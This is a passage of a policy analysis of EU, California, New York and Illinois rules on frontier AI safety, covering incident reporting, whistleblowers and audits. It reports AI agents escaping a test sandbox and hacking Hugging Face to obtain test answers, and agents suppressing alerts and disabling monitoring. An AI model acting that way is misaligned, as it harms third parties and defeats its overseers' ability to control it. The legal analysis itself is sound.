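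The Code only partly fills the gap that Article 55 leaves on acceptable risk. A company must state and defend its own limit on risk, which gives the AI Office something definite to challenge. But the Code sets no common limit, so a company could choose a lenient one.

### Securing the weights

The Code is more specific about what adequate cybersecurity means. At a minimum, the company must plan for an attack by a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. It must also plan for insiders, including a model that tries to copy its own weights, and for any other attackers it expects. The minimum therefore does not automatically include protection against a foreign intelligence service.

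Samwald and colleagues list the safeguards in detail. The company keeps a register of every device that stores the weights, encrypts stored copies, checks the backgrounds of people with access, and runs models in isolated environments. The company can use a different safeguard that achieves the same purpose.

These duties end once the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. They also do not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, because a thief would gain little. As downloadable models improve, the Code stops requiring this protection for older closed models.

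### The model report

By the time it releases the model, the developer must send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. In the report, the developer explains why it considers the risks acceptable, what would change that judgment, and how it expects to develop the model over the next six months. The report also includes any available reports by outside evaluators and all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each test. Because the examples are random, the developer can't show only the answers that make the model look safe.

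If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must promptly supply its main reasons for proceeding. The Code does not require the AI Office to approve the report before release, so officials may find a serious flaw only after people have started using the model.

The company must update the report if something seriously weakens its case that the model is safe. It generally has to update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months.

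### Responsibility inside the company and whistleblowers

The Code also covers who in the company manages the risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four jobs: overseeing the process, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. Samwald and colleagues recommend that the executive who monitors risk management not also run research or product development, because that executive would then have to question their own launch schedule.

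The Code includes whistleblower protection only among its examples of a "healthy risk culture". A company can show such a culture by telling staff every year about its whistleblower policy, and by not punishing anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks and reasonably believes that information to be true. Punishment includes dismissal, demotion, lawsuits, poor evaluations and a hostile workplace.

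The binding protection comes from the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, which member states implement through their own laws. CSIS describes that regime as already quite strict and says the Code's examples reinforce it. The examples could be most useful where the directive's reach is limited. The directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, but an engineer may know of a danger that involves no breach of a specific rule. It may also do little for someone working in San Francisco under an American contract. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has since opened its own whistleblower channel.

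### Monitoring and incident reports

After release, the developer must keep watching for signs that its risk assessment was wrong, for example in user feedback, known malware or breaches of its terms of use. It must also give independent researchers free access to the most capable released version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to a reference model. The developer may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

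When a serious incident occurs, the deadline for an initial report to the AI Office depends on the harm:

| Deadline | Trigger |
|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 5 days | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of model weights |
| 10 days | Death of a person |
| 15 days | Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights |

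The time limit for reporting an incident starts when the company learns that its model was involved, even indirectly. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. A near miss doesn't require a report of its own, though it may require the company to revise its framework or model report.

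Incidents in 2026 exposed some difficulties in applying the reporting deadlines. OpenAI filed a report about the German-language wiki where its agents had made roughly 18,000 posts, but nobody has explained which duty or deadline it fell under, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. If this was a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI had to report it within five days of learning about it, but the filing date is undisclosed, so outsiders can't tell whether it met the deadline. If taking over a dormant wiki was not serious enough, there was no deadline. The attack on RubyGems, which OpenAI failed to report, fits the five-day category more clearly.

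Accounts of what the Commission knew also conflict. Officials told reporters on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them of hacking incidents before these became public, according to Foo (2026). But Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a blog post. Both accounts could be true if the companies told a few officials shortly before publication, but a private briefing may not meet the Code's requirement for a written report.

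*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was still asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The incident reports should already have included the answers to the first two questions, at least for the serious cases.

### What the AI Office and the public receive

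| Document | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Full text within five business days of approval | Summary, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Model report | Full text by release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases; national security law may require redactions | Summary of the risk results and safeguards, on the same condition |
| Incident reports | Initial report within 2 to 15 days, then updates and a final report | No duty to publish |
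| Detailed records of design, testing and safeguards | On request | No duty to publish |

Companies can remove commercially sensitive details from the public summaries, along with anything that would weaken their safeguards. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that is similarly safe to a reference model. The Code also requires publication only when it is necessary, and a company could argue that it isn't because the AI Office already has everything it needs to assess the risk. The Code's publication duty is therefore weaker than CSIS's list of common duties suggests.

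People outside the company therefore depend heavily on the AI Office to read the full documents critically, and the office depends on what companies tell it. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, several nonprofits and researchers urged the EU to build the capacity to check companies' statements independently, including those about compute use and evaluation results.

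## California's vetoed 2024 bill and its 2025 law

California's legislature has passed two frontier AI bills, both by State Senator Scott Wiener. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. SB 1047 would have let courts decide whether a developer had been careful enough and required an outside audit every year. SB 53 mainly requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. After AI agents broke into other companies' computers in 2026, Newsom began asking for some of the duties he had rejected.

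### SB 1047

The final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million at market prices for computing. It would also have covered a modified version of such a model if the modification took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds by regulation.

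A developer's central duty was to take reasonable care to avoid building a model with an unreasonable risk of causing a "critical harm" or substantially helping someone cause one. American courts already use the reasonable care standard in negligence cases. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that committed a serious crime with little human oversight. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could train and test the model but not release it or use it for anything else.

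The bill did not specify how much care was enough. It listed factors for courts to consider, including how good the company's safety protocol was, whether the company followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models. A company could therefore follow its own protocol and still break the law because the protocol was poor, and it could not be sure in advance that its protocol was good enough.

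Before training a model, the developer would have had to put protections in place against sophisticated attackers, write a safety protocol objective and detailed enough for an outsider to tell whether the company was following it, and be able to carry out a full shutdown. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and switching off every copy of the model under the developer's control, including modified copies. Copies that other people had downloaded did not count, so a developer could have published a model's weights without breaking the shutdown rule, though it would still have had to show that publishing them was reasonable.

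From January 2026, the vetoed bill would have required every developer to hire an outside auditor each year and publish the auditor's report with redactions. These audits would have gone further than the compliance audits in later bills because they would have covered all the developer's duties, including reasonable care. An auditor could hardly have checked for reasonable care without judging whether the safeguards were good enough. A senior executive would also have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance.

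Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general. The theft of model weights, a critical failure of controls, or a model acting on its own initiative counted as a safety incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was hurt.

SB 1047 would also have required computing providers to check their customers, much as banks must. The operator of a large computing cluster would have had to identify any customer buying enough capacity to train a covered model, record how the customer paid, and assess whether the customer meant to train one. It would also have had to keep its records for seven years and be able to cut the customer off. These checks could have alerted the state to a developer that had not come forward.

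The largest penalties applied when a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could seek up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for a later one. If the computing cost $1 billion, the limits would be $100 million and $300 million. The attorney general could also seek damages and court orders to change the company's conduct.

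### The veto and the expert report

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) warned that a threshold that misses small but dangerous models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting, and applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. But he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and said a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did not act.

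The objection about small models is fair, but the one about basic functions is weaker. A model that answers customers' questions about their phone bills may also be able to help someone make a nerve agent, and anyone who steals the weights can use it for either. SB 53 has the same 10^26 threshold and also ignores the setting in which a company uses its model, yet Newsom signed it. The duties that SB 53 left out therefore probably better explain why he vetoed the 2024 bill. Pho (2026) recalls in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the 2024 bill had also faced heavy industry opposition and that eight of California's members of Congress had intervened in the debate.

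When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that a group of experts would work out better rules. One of the group's leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed the bill, and her start-up World Labs had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June 2025.

The report proposed an approach called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, explains it as a response to a dilemma about evidence. If lawmakers act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. The approach would let companies design their own safety practices, make them disclose the evidence behind those practices, and give public bodies ways to check what the companies say. The experts also recommended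 third-party assessments. SB 53 cites their work in its opening findings and largely follows it in letting companies design their own safety practices, but adopts much less of the verification they proposed.

### Who owes what under SB 53

As enacted, *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and other training. A business that slightly adjusts another company's model is not a frontier developer, because a developer must itself use, or intend to use, that much computing power.

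A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. According to Brookings, the law as a whole applies to only a handful of companies.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Additional duties above $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None required | Write it, publish it, follow it and review it every year |
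| Transparency report with each new model | Website, contact method, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Summaries of the risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps taken under the framework |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days; within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None |
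| Risk from the company's internal use of its models | None required | Send the state a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets |
| Honesty | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it | No such statements about whether the company follows its framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation; tell covered employees their rights | Run an anonymous internal reporting channel |

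Under SB 53, a smaller frontier developer could publish a transparency report that lists its model's supported languages and intended uses but mentions no tests for dangerous abilities. The act's penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that files no report or hides an incident faces no fine under the act. The attorney general could perhaps use California's Unfair Competition Law against such a developer, since that law bans unlawful business practices generally.

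A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards the company will apply, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. If the company materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so a change can take effect up to a month before the public learns of it.

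Under SB 53, companies can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general see the full safety protocol on request. SB 53 has no such provision, so the attorney general must rely on general powers such as subpoenas.

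The summaries on internal use go to the California Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. They may be among the most useful documents the law produces, because the 2026 break-ins happened during companies' internal work, but they are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

### Catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage or loss. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

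- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model of this kind. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from the model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

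The single-incident rule matters most for cybercrime. If criminals used a model in 20 separate attacks that each caused $100 million in damage, the total would be $2 billion, but no single attack would come close to the threshold.

Developers have to report only "critical safety incidents", which the law defines more narrowly than most people would expect:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury
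- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to bring out that behavior

If a spy copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the company would therefore not have to report the theft under this rule unless someone was hurt. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if the theft increased the risk of a critical harm.

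The 15 days start when the company discovers the incident. The 24-hour warning goes to a suitable authority, such as the police. The ordinary report can be very short, because the reporting form only has to ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether it involved internal use.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 forbids a developer from punishing a covered employee who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report is true, and can make it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal or other punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without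 the report.

The whistleblower protections in California's 2025 law cover few employees. They apply only to those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. SB 1047, the vetoed 2024 bill, would have protected all employees, along with contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risks. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the 2025 law narrowed the group it covers.

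SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place for everyone else, so the word "illusion" overstates the problem. If an engineer who trains models reports that the company skipped a test its framework requires, the general law should protect the engineer, because skipping the test violates SB 53. The engineer has weaker protection when reporting a danger the framework never mentions, because there may be no violation to report.

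A large developer faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can bring a case. For a company that has just crossed the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Delaying a major release could easily cost more, so the fine alone gives a company little reason to hold back a model. Bad publicity or a wider investigation may be a stronger deterrent.

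### How the audit entered the bill and left it

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. The July version already left the content of safety plans to the companies. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill did not "prescribe any particular standards" and required developers only to explain whether and how they managed catastrophic risks.

Amendments that month added a yearly compliance audit, much narrower than the one in SB 1047. The requirement would not have started until 2030, to give the young AI-auditing industry time to grow.

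The bill no longer required an audit when the legislature passed it in September. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. The final law only requires a large developer to describe its approach to using third parties and to summarize how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model. A company could apparently meet the reporting duty by stating that no outside evaluators were involved.

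Other late changes narrowed the bill. The California Assembly's September analysis lists new exemptions, lighter duties for developers with less than $500 million in revenue, and limits on some incident categories so that they cover only events that actually cause harm. The July version would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation. Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature each year. One change broadened the law by lowering the casualty threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 people to more than 50.

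Removing the audit requirement made no difference in 2026, because the first audit was still four years away. The narrower definition of an incident did make a difference within seven months of the law taking effect.

### The first year in force

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its own findings acknowledge that the major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, though not consistently enough.

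The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that reached the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that this level required special safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release. OpenAI replied that the group had misinterpreted the framework's wording. No penalty over the release had become public by early December.

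The July break-in at Hugging Face began as a test of how well two OpenAI models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block such requests. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of their isolated test environment, then hacked Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. According to Pho, the state's position was that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

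*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why the law arguably did not apply. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the category for deceptive models could fit. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but it was unclear whether they had tried to hide this from the company or had just used every available route to the answers. The test was designed to measure hacking skill, so the exception for tests that deliberately provoke deception probably did not excuse OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena think the hardest element to satisfy was a materially higher catastrophic risk, because an attack with little financial damage falls far short of a mass disaster.

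That last point is debatable. SB 53 lists an unsupervised cyberattack as one of the routes to catastrophe, and the agents had just shown that they could carry one out against a real company. But a reporting law should not depend on such a fine argument. As Arnold and Llerena point out, officials often need the details of an incident to decide whether it involved deception or increased the risk, and under SB 53 they may not get those details unless the company has already decided that it did.

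In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This looks closer to the category for deceptive models. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported it to the state, because incident reports are confidential. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of these reports, but without company names.

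### The attorney general's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September. His office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month, the California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He also said his team was "looking very closely" at Anthropic, according to Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026).

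On November 16 Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The complaint alleges that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, and that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about its safety practices. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), it also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI told Boone that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

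The suit relies on the Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community. News accounts mention no claim under SB 53. Using older laws makes sense because Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, and SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines. It also lets him avoid a dispute over whether the attack was a critical safety incident. The Unfair Competition Law's penalty is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the order would matter much more than the fine unless the court counts a great many violations.

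A year after Newsom signed SB 53, the state's most important case against an AI developer was one it could probably have brought without the law.

### Does a company's own plan bind it?

The main criticism of SB 53 is that it holds a developer only to a plan the developer writes itself. The law lists the subjects the plan must cover but sets no minimum standard for most of them. A developer can choose a high threshold for dangerous abilities, promise modest safeguards, and comply by following that plan.

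The 2025 law can reward vagueness. Suppose one company's framework promises that outside biologists will test each model for ten days, and another's promises "appropriate expert testing". If both spend three days on the tests, the first company has broken the law and could be fined $1 million. The second probably hasn't, although its model is no safer. A cautious lawyer would advise the first company to make its framework vaguer.

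Supporters reply that a published plan becomes enforceable, which improves on the Seoul commitments. Under SB 53, a large developer must "implement" and "comply with" its framework, can't make misleading claims about its compliance, and must publicly justify any material change. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute has warned that many leading developers are quietly walking back safety commitments. SB 53 still allows large developers to do this, but the duty to justify changes makes it visible to the public.

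The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex supports both sides. OpenAI's framework was public and specific enough for the Midas Project to argue that OpenAI had broken a promise in it. But OpenAI had written the disputed sentence itself and could defend the reading that suited it. SB 1047 would have made such disputes less likely by requiring protocols detailed enough for a third party to check.

Enforcement also depends on someone noticing the violation. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the state will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The first year largely supports this. A watchdog made the first accusation, Hugging Face detected the July attack itself, and the figure of 80 incidents emerged only after an investigation. A compliance audit, which Illinois has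 since adopted, would help detect violations that leave a record inside the company, but it wouldn't fix a weak plan.

Singer and colleagues defend SB 53 as a first step that will produce evidence for better laws, but they want California to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They are not entirely detached, since one of them has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic. Their defense is reasonable for a law passed in 2025, but it depends on the reports containing useful evidence, and the law apparently did not require a report on the largest known incident of its first year.

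### Attempts to strengthen the law

A month after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said California should amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, including a "kill switch" for AI models in an emergency (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). He also used the order to pursue independent safety audits (Cirrone, 2026, *Newsom advances AI 'kill switch' mandate under new California executive order*). SB 1047 had included both a kill switch and independent audits.

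Some of SB 53's backers had lost confidence in it. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, said it may have made Californians "somewhat safer, but certainly not safe". In November Newsom's administration published an 85-page report with dozens of recommendations, including baseline safety standards, and in early December he said he would issue another order so that agencies could prepare for new laws before they passed, according to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026). Baseline standards would address the main criticism of SB 53, that it lets each company decide how little to promise. Newsom still calls the 2024 veto "the right decision at the time".

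The legislature had not amended SB 53 when its new session opened in December 2026. That week Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, described in Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). It would lower the casualty threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, cover more companies, and let a state agency shut down models in an emergency. It would also require companies to report loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face attack. The attack injured nobody, so lowering the casualty threshold alone would not have made it reportable. Wiener, who wrote SB 53, supports amending it.

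Lawmakers can't take up AB 1 until January 2027, when Newsom leaves office, so his successor would decide whether to sign or veto it.

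## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315

California's SB 53 became the model for New York and Illinois. New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill in June 2025, but replaced it in March 2026 with a text that closely follows California's. Illinois copied most of the same text and added the yearly outside audit that California had dropped.

### How the RAISE Act changed

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version Gounardes introduced on March 27, 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), had much in common with SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed. It barred large developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also required them to hire an outside auditor every year, publish a redacted audit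 report, and show the attorney general the full report on request.

A separate section protected employees who warned the company or the attorney general about such risks, even if the company had broken no law. It covered corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risks. A company that retaliated could owe each affected employee up to $10,000 per violation.

The audit and the employee section were both removed before the legislature passed the bill in June. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) wrongly lists both among the things the 2026 amendment removed, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) wrongly says New York initially passed the audit. The June text, which the New York State Senate printed under the same title as the first version, contains neither. The NYU center blames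 heavy industry influence for the loss of the audit. If that is right, the lobbying succeeded within three months, while the bill was still in the legislature.

| Subject | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed June 2025, signed December 2025 | Amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the fullest duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models, including one that cost over $5 million | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
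| Size of disaster | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages | Same | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Special whistleblower protection | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on deploying unreasonably risky models | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
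| Maximum penalty | 5% of the cost of training compute, then 15% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

For a company that had spent $1 billion on training compute, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $50 million to $10 million and then to $1 million.

### The governor's amendment

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the June text on December 19, 2025, only after the legislature had agreed to change it. In an accompanying memo, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Legislators introduced the agreed changes on January 6, 2026, and finished passing them on March 11. Hochul signed them on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

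The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives July 1, 2027, but the amending statute, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, expressly sets the January date. The stricter June text was due to take effect on March 19, 2026, 90 days after it became law. It was therefore apparently in force for eight days, until Hochul signed the amendment that postponed and replaced it.

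The amendment repealed the whole of the earlier text. Among the provisions that disappeared were:

- the ban on deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the duty to have safeguards against such a risk
- the duty to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests
- the state's right to see a company's safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law requires
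- the attorney general's express power under the act to ask a court to order a company to change its conduct
- the coverage of smaller models made by distillation, which means training a model on a larger model or its outputs to give it similar abilities

Hochul's complaint about specificity is partly justified, because the June text never defined an unreasonable risk. But the amendment removed the duty instead of defining the term. It also removed the rule that covered distilled models costing more than $5 million to train. A distilled model now counts only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations, and developers can easily stay below that, so the act does less to address the objection that compute thresholds miss small but dangerous models.

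The new definition of a reportable incident may matter even more. The June text required developers to report the theft of weights, a critical failure of controls, or a model acting on its own initiative, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone was hurt. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face arguably met that description. The amended act uses California's four narrow categories, so it would leave the same doubt about whether OpenAI had to report the attack.

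Other amendments made the RAISE Act stricter. They cut the casualty threshold by about half and added a model evading human control as a separate way a catastrophe could occur. The amended act also places duties on smaller frontier developers, while the June text applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million on computing. But the amended act's penalties for missing or misleading documents and unreported incidents apply only to large developers.

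The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees have less protection than they might have had. New York's general labor law still forbids employers from punishing workers who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to the public. Unlike California's law, the act does not require companies to set up an anonymous reporting channel.

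### Where New York goes further than California

New York requires reports within 72 hours, much sooner than California's 15 days. If a company learned on a Monday morning that one of its models had deceived it in a way that clearly increased the risk of a catastrophe, the company would have to tell New York by Thursday morning but could wait until Tuesday of the week after next to tell California.

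The period starts when the company determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe so. The act doesn't specify which takes precedence, and a company might argue that it can finish its own investigation before the period starts. A court would probably reject that argument because it would defeat much of the purpose of a short deadline.

The amended act also requires a large developer's safety framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each of the ten subjects on California's list. This is slightly stricter than California's law, which only requires a description of how the developer approaches them. The difference could help the attorney general against a company that promises only appropriate testing, although the act sets no minimum standard for the tests.

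The more important addition is an office with the power to write rules, housed in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers in New York. The office can require companies to report or publish more than the act requires, including information after an incident and copies of their safety frameworks. It could perhaps use this power to collect reports on near misses that fall outside the four incident categories. It would have more trouble restoring the audit or the deployment ban by rule, because its power to add duties concerns information and the legislature had removed both.

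The office can give other government bodies incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal use, and these documents remain exempt from New York's public records law. In September 2026, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposed sharing such reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. States without a frontier AI law could then learn about incidents that companies have no duty to report to them. From January 2028 the office must also publish a yearly report with anonymized information about incidents.

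Large developers must register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The registration, which the act calls a disclosure statement, gives the company's names, addresses and contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, along with anyone who did in the previous five years. The company must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if the information changes materially. It also pays a share of the office's costs, which gives New York a way to fund supervision without asking the legislature for more money each year.

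The office can impose a penalty of only $1,000 a day for failing to register, so a company that ignored the duty for a year would owe $365,000 plus its unpaid fees. For the other main violations, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for the first and up to $3 million for each later one. California's limit stays at $1 million for repeat violations. The New York act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations.

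The act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. That probably excludes very few models, since the large developers sell to customers there. The act exempts Empire AI, a public-private research consortium, and universities in the state when they do academic research.

### Preparing for enforcement

The new office is called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust). It got its first full-time employee only in September 2026, when Hochul appointed Marc Gilman as deputy director (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman is a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company. At the news conference where she announced his appointment, Hochul said the state could also look into requiring a "kill switch" for AI models. The week before, Attorney General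 Letitia James had publicized a portal where technology workers can report dangerous AI development, which partly makes up for the missing whistleblower section.

DIGIT opened registration on November 10. A week later, James announced her own enforcement unit, led by Cristy Phillips, a lawyer from her office, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. James was still hiring for the unit less than seven weeks before the act was due to take effect, so New York may need time before it can examine companies' documents closely. Spotting a company that hasn't registered should be easy, however.

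### Whom the Illinois law covers, and from when

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* dates the signature to July 7, but the Daily Herald and the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* report that he signed it on a Monday, which was July 6. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

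The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, has the same compute and revenue thresholds and the same definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident as California's law and New York's amended act.

From January 2027, frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Large developers must register every year and pay fees. The duties to publish and follow a safety framework and to hire an auditor begin on January 1, 2028. A company that first qualifies as a large developer after that date has 90 days before its audit duty begins.

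SB 315 protects the same narrow group of employees as California's law and leaves the general Illinois whistleblower law in place for everyone else. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Illinois also bars its cities from regulating frontier models.

### The Illinois audit

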